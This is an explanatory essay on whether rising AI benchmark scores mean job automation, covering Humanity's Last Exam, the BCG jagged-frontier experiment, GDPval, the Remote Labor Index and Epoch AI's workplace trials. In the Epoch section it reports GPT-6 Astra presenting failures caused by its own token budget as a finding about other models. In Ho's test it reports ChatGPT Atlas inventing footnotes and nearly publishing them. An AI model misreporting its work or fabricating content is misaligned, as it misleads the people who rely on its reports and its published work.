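# Do AI Benchmark Gains Translate into Job Automation?

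## What is disputed, and the experiment that named the jagged frontier

Developers compare AI systems using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule, and scores on many of them have climbed steeply since 2025. On Humanity's Last Exam, a test of 2,500 difficult academic questions, the highest score its makers reported for the full set in early 2025 was 8%, by OpenAI's o1 model. *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026), Anthropic's launch announcement of November 2026, reported a score of 74.2% for Claude Fable 5.2 with software tools. People disagree about what a rise like this implies for paid jobs. Some of the disagreement is about evidence, but a good part of it arises because people use the same words to defend different claims.

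Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) created *Humanity's Last Exam* because older tests no longer distinguished the best AI models. The leading large language models (the kind of system behind ChatGPT) already scored above 90% on MMLU, a popular exam covering many subjects. Researchers call a benchmark saturated when the best systems all score near the top. The organisers collected harder questions from nearly 1,000 contributors, mostly professors, researchers and people with graduate degrees. Every question needed a short, unambiguous answer that a grader could check. The organisers first tried each question on several leading models and rejected it if the models got it right. They logged more than 70,000 attempts. The models failed about 13,000 questions, which then went to human reviewers.

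The 8% was low partly by design, as Phan and colleagues acknowledge, because they had filtered out many of the questions that models of the day could answer. It was also the best result only among models that could take the whole exam. Two that could not process images scored 8.5% and 13.4% on the text-only questions. The 8% and the 74.2% also come from different set-ups, because o1 worked without tools and Fable 5.2 had them. Claude Mythos Preview, an earlier Anthropic model, scored 56.8% on its own and 64.7% when it could search the web and run code, according to a web page of notes on Anthropic's testing, also titled *Humanity's Last Exam*. If tools help Fable 5.2 by a similar amount, it would score somewhere in the mid-60s without them, which is still a very large rise from 8%.

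Phan and colleagues thought it plausible that models would pass 50% on their benchmark by the end of 2025. They wrote that a high score would demonstrate expert-level performance on closed questions with verifiable answers, but would not by itself indicate an ability to do research autonomously. The same caution applies to most jobs, because few consist of answering closed questions.

### Tasks, projects and jobs

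A task is one piece of work, such as drafting a press release. A project is a complete commission that ends in a deliverable, such as a product launch plan. A job is a changing set of tasks plus responsibility for them.

People discussing automation often confuse three claims: that AI can do a task, that AI can finish a project unaided, and that an employer needs fewer people. Evidence for one is weak evidence for the others. A model that can do every step of a project may still fail to deliver it, because somebody has to work out what the client wants and notice when an early step has gone wrong. An employer whose projects take less labour may sell more of them and keep the same staff. An employer may also need fewer people even if AI finishes no projects unaided, provided the remaining staff work fast enough with its help.

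Some observers think benchmark scores overstate usefulness, because tests reward short, checkable answers and real work seldom takes that form. Others accept the scores as a sound measure of ability and attribute any missing effect on jobs to slow adoption by firms. A third group looks to benchmarks built from professional work, such as GDPval (graded samples of work from many occupations) and the Remote Labor Index (real freelance projects), and thinks the low scores on them are rising fast. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz is close to this last view. In *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026), he treated the model's jump on the Remote Labor Index as proof that it can handle work that was previously impossible for AI, but he expected no appreciable improvement over Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 for most everyday purposes.

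These positions are more compatible than the debate makes them seem. A benchmark score can overstate a tool's current usefulness and still be rising quickly, and firms can be slow to adopt a tool that is also less useful than its scores suggest.

### The consulting experiment

Much of the vocabulary of the dispute comes from a 2023 experiment with the management consulting firm Boston Consulting Group (BCG), in which the firm's consultants used OpenAI's GPT-4, then the most capable model available. *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, 2026) describes the results. The team, which included Ethan Mollick of the Wharton School, released a working paper in September 2023, and *Organization Science* published the final version in March 2026. The "jagged frontier" is the uneven boundary between tasks AI does well and tasks it does badly. This boundary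 does not match how hard people find the tasks, so a worker can cross it without warning.

The experiment involved 758 early-career consultants, about 7% of the firm's individual-contributor consulting staff. They had reason to try hard, because honest effort earned a credit toward annual bonuses, the bottom 5% of performers lost that credit, and supervisors heard about the top 20%. Each consultant did one of two exercises, after first doing a similar task without AI to set a baseline. For the exercise itself, a random draw assigned them to work with no AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 plus short training videos and documents on how to prompt it.

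In one exercise, 385 consultants completed 18 tasks that took a new shoe for an underserved market from idea to launch. The tasks included proposing ten ideas, segmenting the footwear market, drafting a press release, and writing a memo to inspire employees. They counted as "inside the frontier" because the researchers had confirmed in pretests that GPT-4 could produce useful work on them from straightforward prompts. Business school students graded the answers from 1 to 10 without knowing who had used AI.

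Averaged over the two AI groups, consultants with GPT-4 completed 12.2% more tasks than those without it, or roughly 92% of the 18 tasks instead of 82%. They were 25.1% faster, measured by the time to reach the last task, and their answers scored about 32% higher for quality. Consultants in both halves of the ability range improved, and those who had done worse on the baseline task gained more.

The graders who found higher quality may simply have liked the way GPT-4 writes. Dell'Acqua and colleagues had design students with footwear experience grade all 18 tasks again, and the gains were larger. But when such graders scored only the creativity of individual shoe ideas, the advantage shrank to between 12% and 14%. The benefit seems real, but its size depends a good deal on what graders are asked to judge.

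The remaining 373 consultants did the other exercise. The researchers wanted a problem that consultants would excel at but GPT-4 would struggle with unless it had extensive guidance, so that nobody could solve it by pasting in the instructions. They adapted an existing business case of the kind BCG uses in job interviews. It came with a spreadsheet of company data and a file of interviews with insiders. The spreadsheet looked complete, but a careful reader of the interviews would find details that changed how to interpret the numbers. GPT-4 reached the wrong conclusion when given the instructions, the data and the interviews together. The team ran several rounds of pretests to make sure that the case fell outside the frontier.

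Participants had to tell the company's chief executive which of its brands had the most potential for growth and suggest ways to improve that brand. The choice of brand was either right or wrong. Dell'Acqua and colleagues reported the following group averages for both exercises.

| Outcome | No AI | GPT-4 | GPT-4 with training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shoe exercise: quality (1–10) | 4.38 | 5.68 | 5.86 |
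| Shoe exercise: share of tasks completed | 82% | 91% | 93% |
| Shoe exercise: minutes to reach the last task | 84 | 61 | 65 |
| Business case: correct recommendation | 84.5% | 70.6% | 60% |
| Business case: minutes spent | 38 | 31 | 26 |
| Business case: coherence of the argument (1–10) | 5.86 | 6.90 | 7.33 |

On the business case, AI users were on average 19 percentage points less likely to be correct. (The paper's abstract gives this as "19% less likely", but relative to the control group's success rate, the drop is closer to 23%.) The GPT-4 users who had received training did worst. Their gap with the untrained users is significant only at the 10% level, which is weak evidence that training does harm. But the trained group also spent the least time on the case, so they may have trusted the tool more and checked it less.

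The coherence scores are perhaps the more troubling result for an employer. Graders who did not know the right answer rated how clear, persuasive and well supported each recommendation was. They gave AI users higher marks, even among consultants who had picked the wrong brand. A manager reading those memos would have had less reason than usual to suspect a mistake.

### How far the result stretches

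The researchers assigned access to GPT-4 at random, so the differences between the groups are good evidence of how access affected these people on these tasks. But they chose the tasks with GPT-4's abilities in mind, much as the organisers of Humanity's Last Exam chose questions that models had failed. The 19-point drop therefore measures how much relying on GPT-4 hurt consultants' performance on a task where it was wrong. It does not measure how often such tasks come up in a working week, and Dell'Acqua and colleagues list their use of only one task outside the frontier as a limitation. The plan they registered before the experiment also did not include the idea of a jagged frontier or describe the tasks in detail. The frontier is a later interpretation, though the effects of AI access on each task do not depend on it.

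The experiment provides little evidence about unaided automation because it had no group in which GPT-4 worked alone. It therefore cannot show how much of the improvement on the shoe tasks came from the consultants' own judgment. It also did not measure hiring. A firm whose staff did only the shoe exercise could in principle manage with about a quarter fewer hours, but no consultant does only that. BCG also judges work by its quality within an agreed time and gives no extra reward for finishing early. Dell'Acqua and colleagues caution that effects may differ in workplaces such as call centres, where speed counts directly.

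The experiment also tested a model that is now very old, GPT-4 as it stood at the end of April 2023. Mollick (2026), in *30 Months on the Exponential (in Charts)*, counted 180 models that are better than GPT-4 was at its release, nineteen of which can run on a modern smartphone. He also charted estimates by the evaluation group METR of how long a piece of human work an AI could complete from one prompt with at least a 50% chance of success. That figure rose from about four minutes in 2024 to 17 hours in April 2026, after which METR said its methods could no longer measure it accurately. According to the paper on the experiment, any given task may move inside the frontier when a new model appears. There is no good reason to expect that a leading system would still fail on the brand case, and the 19-point figure should not appear in arguments about what AI can do in late 2026.

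The general observation that AI ability is uneven in ways people do not anticipate may have lasted. Andrej Karpathy, a prominent AI developer whom Dell'Acqua and colleagues quote, suggested a mechanism in 2025. Developers can train a model by automatically checking its answers and rewarding the correct ones, but only in subjects where a program can verify an answer. Karpathy observed that ability "spikes" near those subjects. If he is right, scores on exams with checkable answers will tend to overstate how well a model performs elsewhere. That counts in favour of those who distrust the scores, although it does not show how large the discrepancy is or whether it is shrinking.

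### "Jagged AGI"

The term has also shifted in meaning. In the BCG experiment it described how people performed when they used AI, but by 2026 Mollick was applying it mainly to what a model can do by itself. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) called Anthropic's new model "almost" artificial general intelligence (AGI), or "Jagged AGI". He took AGI to mean matching most human experts at most intellectual work done on a computer. That definition leaves out physical work, dealing with other people, and most actual jobs, in which using a computer is one task among many.

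Mollick based this judgment on a handful of his own trials before the model's public launch, so it is an informed user's impression and not a measurement. In one trial, he told Fable 5.2 to launch a business that would earn at least $20,000 a year and take no more than 20 minutes of his time a month. The model screened 22 ideas and chose a newsletter that would alert equipment sales representatives to park and water projects before they went out to bid. It produced the first issues from the public agendas of 201 city and county governments. Mollick, who teaches entrepreneurship, would have been impressed to get the plan from a team of MBA students at the end of a semester. The trial is evidence that AI can produce a plausible business plan, but Mollick stopped before finding out whether the model could run the business, partly because he worried that it would charge customers for something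 poor.

Mollick says the remaining gaps are no longer mainly simple errors or invented facts. He asked Fable 5.2 to rebuild a notoriously demanding literature course that the poet W. H. Auden taught in 1941, and to make it fun. He and other AI systems checked the finished site and found no major errors, and he thought it would have taken people months to make. But the first version was a joyless fifteen-week course with tests, and the second was a children's game about ringing bells. When he asked why a poem's rhythm or word choice mattered, the model gave confident readings that took no account of what Auden had written about the poems. The model fixed each problem in minutes once Mollick complained, but it had flagged none of them itself. He was not always sure whether the cause was a weakness in the model, a difference in taste, or his own failure to specify what he wanted.

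## Graded samples of paid work: GDPval and the Remote Labor Index

Measuring how often AI meets a professional standard requires independent graders, a professional's version of the same work for comparison, and a larger sample than Mollick's handful of trials. Two benchmarks released in the autumn of 2025 have all three. OpenAI built GDPval from tasks typical of 44 occupations. The Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, and the data company Scale AI built the Remote Labor Index (RLI) from finished freelance projects. In February 2026 the best score was about 74% on GDPval and about 4% on the RLI, so each side of the automation debate could cite a serious measurement of paid work.

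### GDPval

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) covers 44 occupations whose workers together earn about $3 trillion a year. They come from the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP. Within each sector, the paper selected the mostly digital occupations with the largest total wages. An occupation counted as mostly digital if at least 60% of its tasks, weighted by factors such as importance and frequency, were digital.

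Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience then drew on their own work to write 30 tasks for each occupation, or 1,320 in all. Each task has a written request, a deliverable that a professional produced, and often reference files. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026), a review for the research group Epoch AI, describes a task in which an account manager at a medical equipment manufacturer has to prepare a quote in Excel. The model receives the client's request and a price list, and must find the relevant World Health Organization standards online. The tasks take a professional about seven hours on average. At least three people reviewed each task, and OpenAI has published 220 of them.

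To score a model, the researchers gave experts in the relevant occupation the request, the reference files and two or more unlabelled deliverables to rank. Each comparison took more than an hour. Every model attempted each of the 220 public tasks three times, and three experts graded each attempt. The main measure is the win-or-tie rate, the share of comparisons in which graders judged the AI's work at least as good as the professional's. The blinding was imperfect because OpenAI's models used a lot of em dashes and xAI's Grok sometimes mentioned its own name. Experts agreed with one another only 71% of the time, so a single judgment is weak evidence, but each model's score averages nearly 2,000 judgments.

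Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 had the best result in the first round, in September 2025, with 47.6%. It did especially well on formatting and slide layout, while OpenAI's GPT-5 was better at following instructions and getting calculations right. Some of Opus 4.1's lead therefore came from presentation, and an employer who cared mainly about accurate calculations might have preferred GPT-5.

By February 2026 GPT-5.2 Pro had a win-or-tie rate of 74% against professionals (60% wins and 14% ties), according to Brand and Burnham. With that many ties, an equally good model would have scored 57%, so GPT-5.2 Pro was well above parity on these tasks. The 74% does not measure how much of the work in the 44 occupations the model could do, because every occupation has the same number of tasks regardless of how many people work in it, and thirty tasks cannot cover an occupation. About 5% of the tasks have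 also become easier because they assume a date that has since passed. For example, one asks for an outlook on the energy market in the first half of 2025, and a model can now look up what happened.

More recent comparisons come from GDPval-AA, a version of the test that the evaluation company Artificial Analysis runs on the public tasks. When Brand and Burnham reviewed it, an AI judge compared each model's work with other models' work, not with a human's. The results therefore rank models but can't be used to update the 74% figure. In November 2026, Mowshowitz noted that Claude Opus 5.5 still ranked above Fable 5.2 on GDPval-AA.

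### The Remote Labor Index

For *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) collected complete commissions instead of single tasks. They recruited 358 experienced freelancers on Upwork, an online marketplace for freelance work, and bought samples of their past projects for an average of $41 each. After several rounds of review and some additions from other sources, they had 240 projects. Each consists of a brief, the input files and the professional's finished work. The professionals reported spending a mean of 28.9 hours per project, at a mean price of $632.60. The medians are much lower, at 11.5 hours and $200, because a few large commissions raise the means.

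The projects come from 23 of Upwork's 64 categories of work. The researchers left out physical labour, projects that involve dealing with a client, and work such as search engine optimisation, where results take time to appear. They also left out work that graders could not easily inspect in a web browser, such as back-end programming. That last rule tilts the sample toward work that people can look at or listen to.

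In one architecture project, the client supplies a scanned property plan, site photos and measurements, and wants a clean floor plan with dimensions, furniture layout options, and photorealistic images of a redesigned bathroom. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, a July 2026 update, shows how three newer models handled it. Claude Fable 5 produced the most accurate plan and the most detailed 3D model of the three, but a client would not accept its work as finished. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive picture of the bathroom made with an image generator, but its actual 3D model was malformed and had no surface textures.

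Graders compare the AI's deliverable with the professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's as the commissioned work. The automation rate is the share of projects in which they judge the AI's deliverable to be at least as good as the professional's. Mazeika and colleagues first tried a detailed rubric for each project, but found that a deliverable could meet the listed criteria and still fall short of professional standards. Three people now grade each deliverable and the majority decides. The graders agreed more than 94% of the time, but because almost every deliverable fails, they would mostly agree even if they were poor at recognising the rare success.

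The early failures were often basic. Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, the benchmark's public leaderboard, attributes 45.6% of failures to poor quality, including images and 3D models that looked like a child's work. Another 35.7% involved incomplete work, such as a video that stopped too soon. Corrupt, empty or wrongly formatted files accounted for 17.6%, and inconsistencies, such as a house whose design changed between views, for 14.8%. Some deliverables failed in more than one way. The successes were mostly in audio editing, image generation, report writing and data retrieval.

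Human grading is slow and expensive, so the Center for AI Safety built an automated judge that opened both deliverables in real applications. The team adjusted it until its overall pass rate on four earlier AI systems matched the human graders' 3.3%. It then scored GPT-5.5 at 17.9% and Claude Opus 4.8 at 18.8%, while human graders scored them at 6.25% and 8.33%. The judge still ranked the models in nearly the right order. The Center attributes the inflated scores to the fact that judging this work requires the same skill with professional software that AI workers lack. To catch the fake bathroom picture, for example, a judge has to open the 3D file and inspect the geometry. These results are a reason to distrust absolute RLI scores from AI graders, and to be careful with AI-judged rankings where the work is hard to inspect.

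### The rise from 2.5% to 41.3%

Scale Labs published the scores below up to July 2026. The November scores come from Anthropic's product page for Claude Fable 5.2.

| Reported | AI system | Automation rate |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% |
| By February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.17% |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 6.25% |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.33% |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% |
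| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.1 | 17.9% |
| November 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 20.8% |
| November 2026 | Claude Opus 5.5 | 21.3% |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% |

Small differences in this table mean very little. On 240 projects, 2.5% is six successes and 4.17% is ten, and a single project separates GPT-6 Astra from Opus 5.5. Fable 5's score has changed slightly. *AI打工大排行* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, reported it as 16.1% on 218 projects, because US export controls had interrupted the test. Failing all 22 missing projects would have lowered it to 14.6%. The sampling error on a score near 40% is roughly plus or minus six percentage points, so Fable 5.2's lead is far too large to be due to chance.

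Test conditions improved along with the models, which complicates comparisons of their scores. According to Brand and Burnham, agents in the first round had one hour per project and worked on machines with little of the relevant software installed. They could spend up to $30 on each project. The organisers later extended the time limit considerably and installed more software, but Claude Opus 4.5 scored only 3.75%, so the original limits were probably not the main reason for the low early scores.

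The Center for AI Safety changed much more for the July 2026 round. Models had up to 24 hours per project, more than 30 professional applications, and a powerful graphics processor when they needed one. They worked in Claude Code and Codex, the scaffolds that Anthropic and OpenAI sell to programmers, with an added tool for operating a desktop. A second agent inspected each deliverable as a demanding client would and sent it back for revision until it was satisfactory or the project reached its spending cap. The cap was $50 per project, or $150 for Fable 5, which costs more to run. The Center found that the second agent improved results, but it did not say by how much, and it published no scores for older models under the new conditions.

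The new set-up probably doesn't account for most of the rise from Opus 4.6's 4.17% to Fable 5's 15.8%. Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 both had the new set-up, and Fable 5 scored about 7.5 points higher, which is nearly two-thirds of the rise. That leaves about four points for the set-up and the improvement from Opus 4.6 to Opus 4.8 combined. This estimate is rough because Fable 5 had the larger budget and may have made better use of the critic's comments.

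The November jump looks even more like an improvement in the model. Anthropic lists Fable 5.1 at 17.9% and Fable 5.2 at 41.3% in the same table, and Fable 5.2 was not run at its highest effort setting. The table omits the scaffold and the spending cap, so differences in those could explain some of the 23-point gap. But test conditions would have to differ greatly between the two models to explain most of it.

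### What an accepted project costs

If every project used Fable 5's full $150 and clients accepted 15.8% of the results, each accepted project would cost about $950 in AI spending (150 divided by 0.158). The mean price of the professionals' work was a little over $600.

The $950 is an upper limit on AI spending, because the Center for AI Safety set the cap high enough that most projects would finish without reaching it. But it leaves out the cost of checking, and at that acceptance rate somebody has to inspect about six deliverables to find one good one. The comparison also assumes that the accepted projects had an average price. If Fable 5 succeeded mainly on small commissions, closer to the $200 median, it compares less favorably with hiring a person.

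The figure is very sensitive to the acceptance rate. With the same $150 cap, it would fall to about $360 at an acceptance rate of 41.3%. A client who tries AI first must also pay a freelancer whenever the AI fails. If the freelancer charges $630, and ignoring the cost of checking, that client would have spent an average of about $680 per project at Fable 5's acceptance rate. At Fable 5.2's rate, the average would be about $520. On these assumptions, trying AI first went from a small loss in July to a saving of about a sixth in November, compared with hiring a freelancer from the start. However, these prices are for a fixed set of past projects, and OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier* reports that clients' demand on Upwork is shifting.

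### Why 74% on one and 4% on the other

The scoring rules probably explain little of the gap in February 2026, because on both benchmarks people compared the AI's work with a professional's and counted a tie in the AI's favour. The work differed a great deal. Brand and Burnham also reviewed APEX-Agents, a benchmark from the company Mercor that covers investment banking, management consulting and corporate law.

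| | GDPval | APEX-Agents | RLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of tasks | Devised by professionals | Devised by professionals, then made harder for AI | Real freelance projects |
| Typical output | Documents and spreadsheets | Text answers | Images, video, audio, 3D models |
| Mean human time | 7 hours | 2 hours | 29 hours |
| Grading | Experts compare with human work | AI checks against a rubric | Experts compare with human work |
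| Best score, February 2026 | 74% | 30% | 4% |

Brand and Burnham were not surprised by the low RLI scores, because the projects are long and AI models are generally weak with anything other than text. The weakness with non-text work seems the better explanation. Most GDPval tasks are research and writing, which the models already did well, while a typical RLI project produces something a client will look at or play.

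The scaffolds made this weakness worse. One version of the RLI set-up used a Linux desktop, which cannot run Photoshop or the design program Fusion 360, so agents used less capable substitutes. In another version, agents generated video with Google's Veo, which tends to garble text. For GDPval, OpenAI's models had web search and a tool for running code, which suit documents and spreadsheets much better than the RLI tools suited design and video work.

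The Center for AI Safety later found evidence against project length as an explanation. When it grouped RLI projects by how long they had taken a professional, the models' success rates did not fall as the hours increased, and if anything rose slightly. The models could not do some work that is quick for a skilled person, such as transcribing music or playtesting a real-time game, but they could finish in minutes some digital art and coding that would take a person hours. This is another example of the jagged frontier, and it means that "time horizon" estimates like METR's fit freelance work badly.

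A model with the 17-hour horizon estimated in April 2026 should succeed on at least half of all tasks shorter than 17 hours. More than half of RLI projects are that short, so the model would pass more than a quarter of the benchmark if the estimate carried over, but the best score in July was 15.8%.

The difference between real and devised work is also smaller than it may seem. RLI projects come from real transactions, and the public examples contain many fiddly details that take people a long time. But the organisers cleaned them up so that each brief and its files contain everything needed, as in GDPval. Providing everything up front is less artificial for the RLI than for GDPval's office tasks, because freelancers often start with little more than a brief.

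APEX-Agents tasks are short and mostly end in text, yet the best model scored only 30%, so neither length nor media files can explain the low score. The benchmark's creators deliberately filled the working folders with duplicate files and half-finished projects for other clients, and they used AI models to help make the tasks harder. Brand and Burnham suspect that the benchmark's scaffold, with 79 tools, also held models back. Even so, the low score is evidence that GDPval's high scores depend partly on how neatly it presents the work.

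The benchmarks still rank models differently. Fable 5.2 scored nearly twice as high as Opus 5.5 on the RLI but ranked below it on GDPval-AA. The AI judge may explain some of this difference, but the simplest explanation is that the tests measure different abilities. An employer would learn little from the RLI about which model to use for spreadsheets and reports, or from GDPval about which to use for animation.

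### What saturation would leave undone

Brand and Burnham expect progress on all three benchmarks to accompany real usefulness, but they do not think that even saturation would mean whole jobs are automated. On these benchmarks, the model gets one instruction, works alone and hands in its output. The brief does not change halfway through, and the model does not need to know the company's policies or what the client disliked last time. Brand and Burnham expect something closer to what has happened in programming, where people do less of the work by hand and spend more time planning, delegating and checking.

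Patwardhan and colleagues are similarly cautious about GDPval. They excluded tasks that require extensive unwritten knowledge, proprietary software or communication with other people, and they found that models did worse when the request contained less context. A high win-or-tie rate is good evidence that a model can do well-specified pieces of office work, and 41.3% on the RLI is good evidence that it can complete a substantial minority of well-specified freelance projects. Neither benchmark tests whether it can manage without the specification, and when Epoch AI tried six models on its own staff's work, none met its standard for an employee, as Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*

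## Trials inside real workplaces

When an organisation tests AI on its own work, it can include much of what GDPval and the Remote Labor Index leave out. An employee often has to find the files for a task, decide which ones matter and notice what is missing. Many standards are also unwritten, so a designer learns what the organisation considers a good chart from earlier charts and colleagues' comments. The person who judges the work also needs to use it, so a mistake that an outside grader might forgive could end up in a publication.

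### Why scores run ahead of usefulness

*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) gives three reasons why AI does better on benchmarks than in practice. Designers often calibrate tests to show how new AI systems improve on old ones, not how they compare with people. Designers also tend to choose tasks that are easy to grade. Finally, developers sometimes train models to score well on a particular benchmark.

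The lack of realistic tests also has a historical explanation. Ten years ago, language model researchers seldom thought of their models as doing economically useful work, because the models were nowhere near capable of it. Cheap, simple tests were a sensible way to measure progress. The models then improved faster than many researchers expected, and tests that had looked like distant goals became obsolete before anyone had built more realistic ones.

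These reasons apply more to Humanity's Last Exam than to GDPval and the Remote Labor Index, where people compare the AI's work with a professional's. Developers could still train towards GDPval because some of its tasks are public, though this doesn't show that they have. The bigger problem with GDPval and the Remote Labor Index is probably that their tasks are so tidy.

### Anson Ho tries to automate his own job

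In Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026), senior researcher Anson Ho picked three tasks from his own work that he expected to be hard for AI, and spent 30 to 60 minutes trying to get a system to do each one. He counted a result as a success only if he would use it.

Claude Code had to rebuild the interactive website for Epoch's economic model of automation, which has more than forty parameters, from the research paper and the original site. The page worked, but many of its predictions were far from the official model's, and it lacked features such as a mode for comparing settings.

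Claude Opus 4.5 had to write an article that Ho had already written, about how well people had forecast AI progress in 2025. Its first draft had no graphs, left out some of the survey questions, and gave unsupported explanations for the forecasters' errors. Ho gave it about forty comments over two rounds of feedback. The model added the graphs but put text in the wrong places on them, and the article still had many inaccuracies. Ho decided he would be better off rewriting it from scratch.

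The last task was to move a finished article from Google Docs to Epoch's website and to Substack, a newsletter platform. This tedious work takes Ho about two hours. Claude, working through a browser extension, could not copy and paste the whole text. OpenAI's ChatGPT Atlas copied the main text to Substack but made up the footnotes. At one point its cursor hovered over the button that would have sent the version with the made-up footnotes to more than ten thousand subscribers.

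Ho also forecast when AI would do each task well enough for him to use the result.

| Task | Chance of success by the end of 2026 | Even chance of success by |
|---|---|---|
| Rebuild the website | 10% | Late 2027 |
| Write the article, with two rounds of comments | 5% | Late 2028 or early 2029 |
| Publish the article | 10% | Mid-2028 |

Ho expects writing to hold out longer than building the website, although he finds writing much easier. He does not expect to lose his job as soon as AI can do all three tasks, because he would move on to whatever AI still did badly. If Claude became better than Epoch's staff at preparing podcast questions, for example, the hard part would be asking good follow-up questions during the recording. Ho thinks this kind of shift can continue for a surprisingly long time, but he expects it to end.

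### The Epoch Automation Reports

Kelly Hong and Greg Burnham expanded Ho's exercise into the Epoch Automation Reports. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe the October 2026 round, in which six models each attempted 11 tasks drawn from work at Epoch. The tasks covered graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres, and research design. Each model had its own workspace and Google account, about as much context as a new employee would get, and one attempt at each task with no human help.

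Epoch scored the results against rubrics based on what it expects of its staff. A score of 100% would mean Epoch was content to automate the task. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led with an average of 65%. The leading models did best at clearly defined work such as coding and data analysis. Open-weight models, which anyone can download, struggled even with this work.

Hong and colleagues found that AI systems could suggest promising research directions but had trouble turning them into experiments worth running. In one research task, which included running a pilot experiment on other AI models, GPT-6 Astra set the token budget (the cap on how much text a model may generate) too low for the models it was studying, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. Astra then reported these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities, although its own settings had caused them.

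For a design task, Fable 5.1 received many examples of Epoch's graphics and had to make a new one in the same style. Its graph contained too much information to communicate anything effectively. An Epoch designer who did the same task made a clean, simple chart. The rule that Fable 5.1 broke may never have been written down, and the model did not infer it from the examples.

Epoch's set originally included a basic chart-making task, but Epoch removed it because Fable 5.1 could produce an acceptable chart on the first attempt most of the time. Epoch now partly automates that step in its daily work. This is the project's best evidence that a model can take over a real task, but the scores don't include it. If Epoch keeps removing tasks as models master them, the average score could stay well below 100% for years while AI does more and more of the organisation's work. Tracking progress over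 time therefore requires counting the removed tasks as well.

### Why 65% of a rubric is not 65% of a job

Hong and colleagues would have rejected or sent back for revision every submission from the leading models if an employee had handed it in. The points a model earns may also be the easy ones. In the pilot experiment, Astra could have earned points for a plausible question and a clear write-up, even though the mistake in the token budget undermined the conclusion.

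A model's rubric score can be much higher than its success rate. If a task has ten requirements and a model meets each one 65% of the time, independently of the others, it will meet all ten on only about 1.3% of attempts. At 95% per requirement it would succeed about 60% of the time, and at 99% about 90%. Real mistakes tend to cluster, which makes complete successes more common than this. Still, a model could improve for a long time with little effect on how much work an employer can hand over, and then take over many tasks in quick succession.

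A perfect rubric score might not be enough either, as the Remote Labor Index found when it tried rubrics. Epoch's staff know their own work well, so their rubrics may have fewer gaps, but a rubric can only list faults that somebody anticipated.

### The November test and the Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch published a second round on 17 November. It included Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and four other models, and again none met the standard Epoch sets for employees. Hong notes that Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra top the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many benchmarks into one score per model. According to a page of notes titled *Epoch AI*, the index uses item response theory, a statistical method from educational testing that estimates the difficulty of tests and the ability of test-takers together. This lets Epoch compare models that have taken different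 benchmarks.

Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Fable 5.2 scored a record 174 on the index. In October, Fable 5.1 had scored 166 and GPT-6 Astra 169. Part of the increase may come from a change in the calculation, because Epoch AI moved the index to a new statistical model on 4 November (*Our latest work*). As with IQ, the scale's spacing depends on modelling assumptions, so the eight points between Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2 do not correspond to any fixed amount of extra work.

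A single score also hides differences between subjects. Lee calculated separate scores by subject in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. Astra set a record of 170 in mathematics but scored 164 in software engineering, behind Fable 5.1's 167. On Epoch's own tasks, the two models were roughly tied.

Fable 5.2 more than doubled Fable 5.1's automation rate on the Remote Labor Index, yet it still did not meet Epoch's standard in November. It may have come much closer than Fable 5.1 did, since a yes-or-no result doesn't measure how far short a model fell.

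### One small organisation, eleven tasks

Epoch is a small research organisation, and its work is not typical of office jobs. With only 11 tasks and one attempt at each, luck could easily explain a difference of a few points between models. The graders' knowledge of the work helps them catch errors like Astra's, but it also lets their own taste affect the grades, and another client might have accepted the cluttered graph. The test is harsher than a real job in one respect, because a new employee who submits a flawed draft normally gets comments and another try.

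Other organisations have found similar shortfalls. In August 2026, Berk Kalelioğlu of the analysis firm AIMultiple described a test in which 12 models had to do the job of a benchmark team. Each model had two attempts at inventing a benchmark, building it, running four models through it and reporting the results. The attempts were graded against a rubric that the models never saw. None of the 24 attempts met every criterion, and all of them failed the same six.

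Results are better for ordinary commercial programming. Specific Labs' *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026) tested models on ten tasks in private code licensed from real businesses, involving work such as billing, tax and moving customers between systems. Because the code is not on the public internet, models are less likely to have seen the solutions in training. They also had to follow each company's own conventions. Fable 5.1, working in Claude Code, succeeded in 38.8% of its attempts. Ten tasks is a very small sample, but a model that fully completes more than a third of such work is already useful to a business that can tell which attempts succeeded.

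The models in all these tests will soon be out of date, so it matters whether the gap between tests and workplaces is closing. *Thoughts by a non-economist on AI and economics* (2025) argues that real work imposes a "messiness tax" on AI, but that the tax may be fixed. If messiness divides the length of the tasks a model can handle by a constant, that length grows as fast in real work as in benchmarks, and performance on real work lags by a fixed amount of time.

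Ho cites figures that allow a rough estimate of the lag for tasks that involve operating a computer by sight. METR's time horizons are 40 to 100 times shorter for these tasks than for its main set, but both double about twice a year. That gap equals about 5.3 to 6.6 doublings, so visual computer use would trail by roughly three years. Time horizons are an imperfect guide to paid work, as the Remote Labor Index showed, and nobody has established that the gap is constant for judgment or taste. If it is, the failures at Epoch are evidence of a delay rather than a lasting barrier.

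### Whether unfinished work saves time

A model can be useful without meeting an employer's standard. A worker may be able to correct a flawed draft faster than they could write their own, and Hong and colleagues agree that flawed output can help. But a person still has to evaluate the output and fix each mistake.

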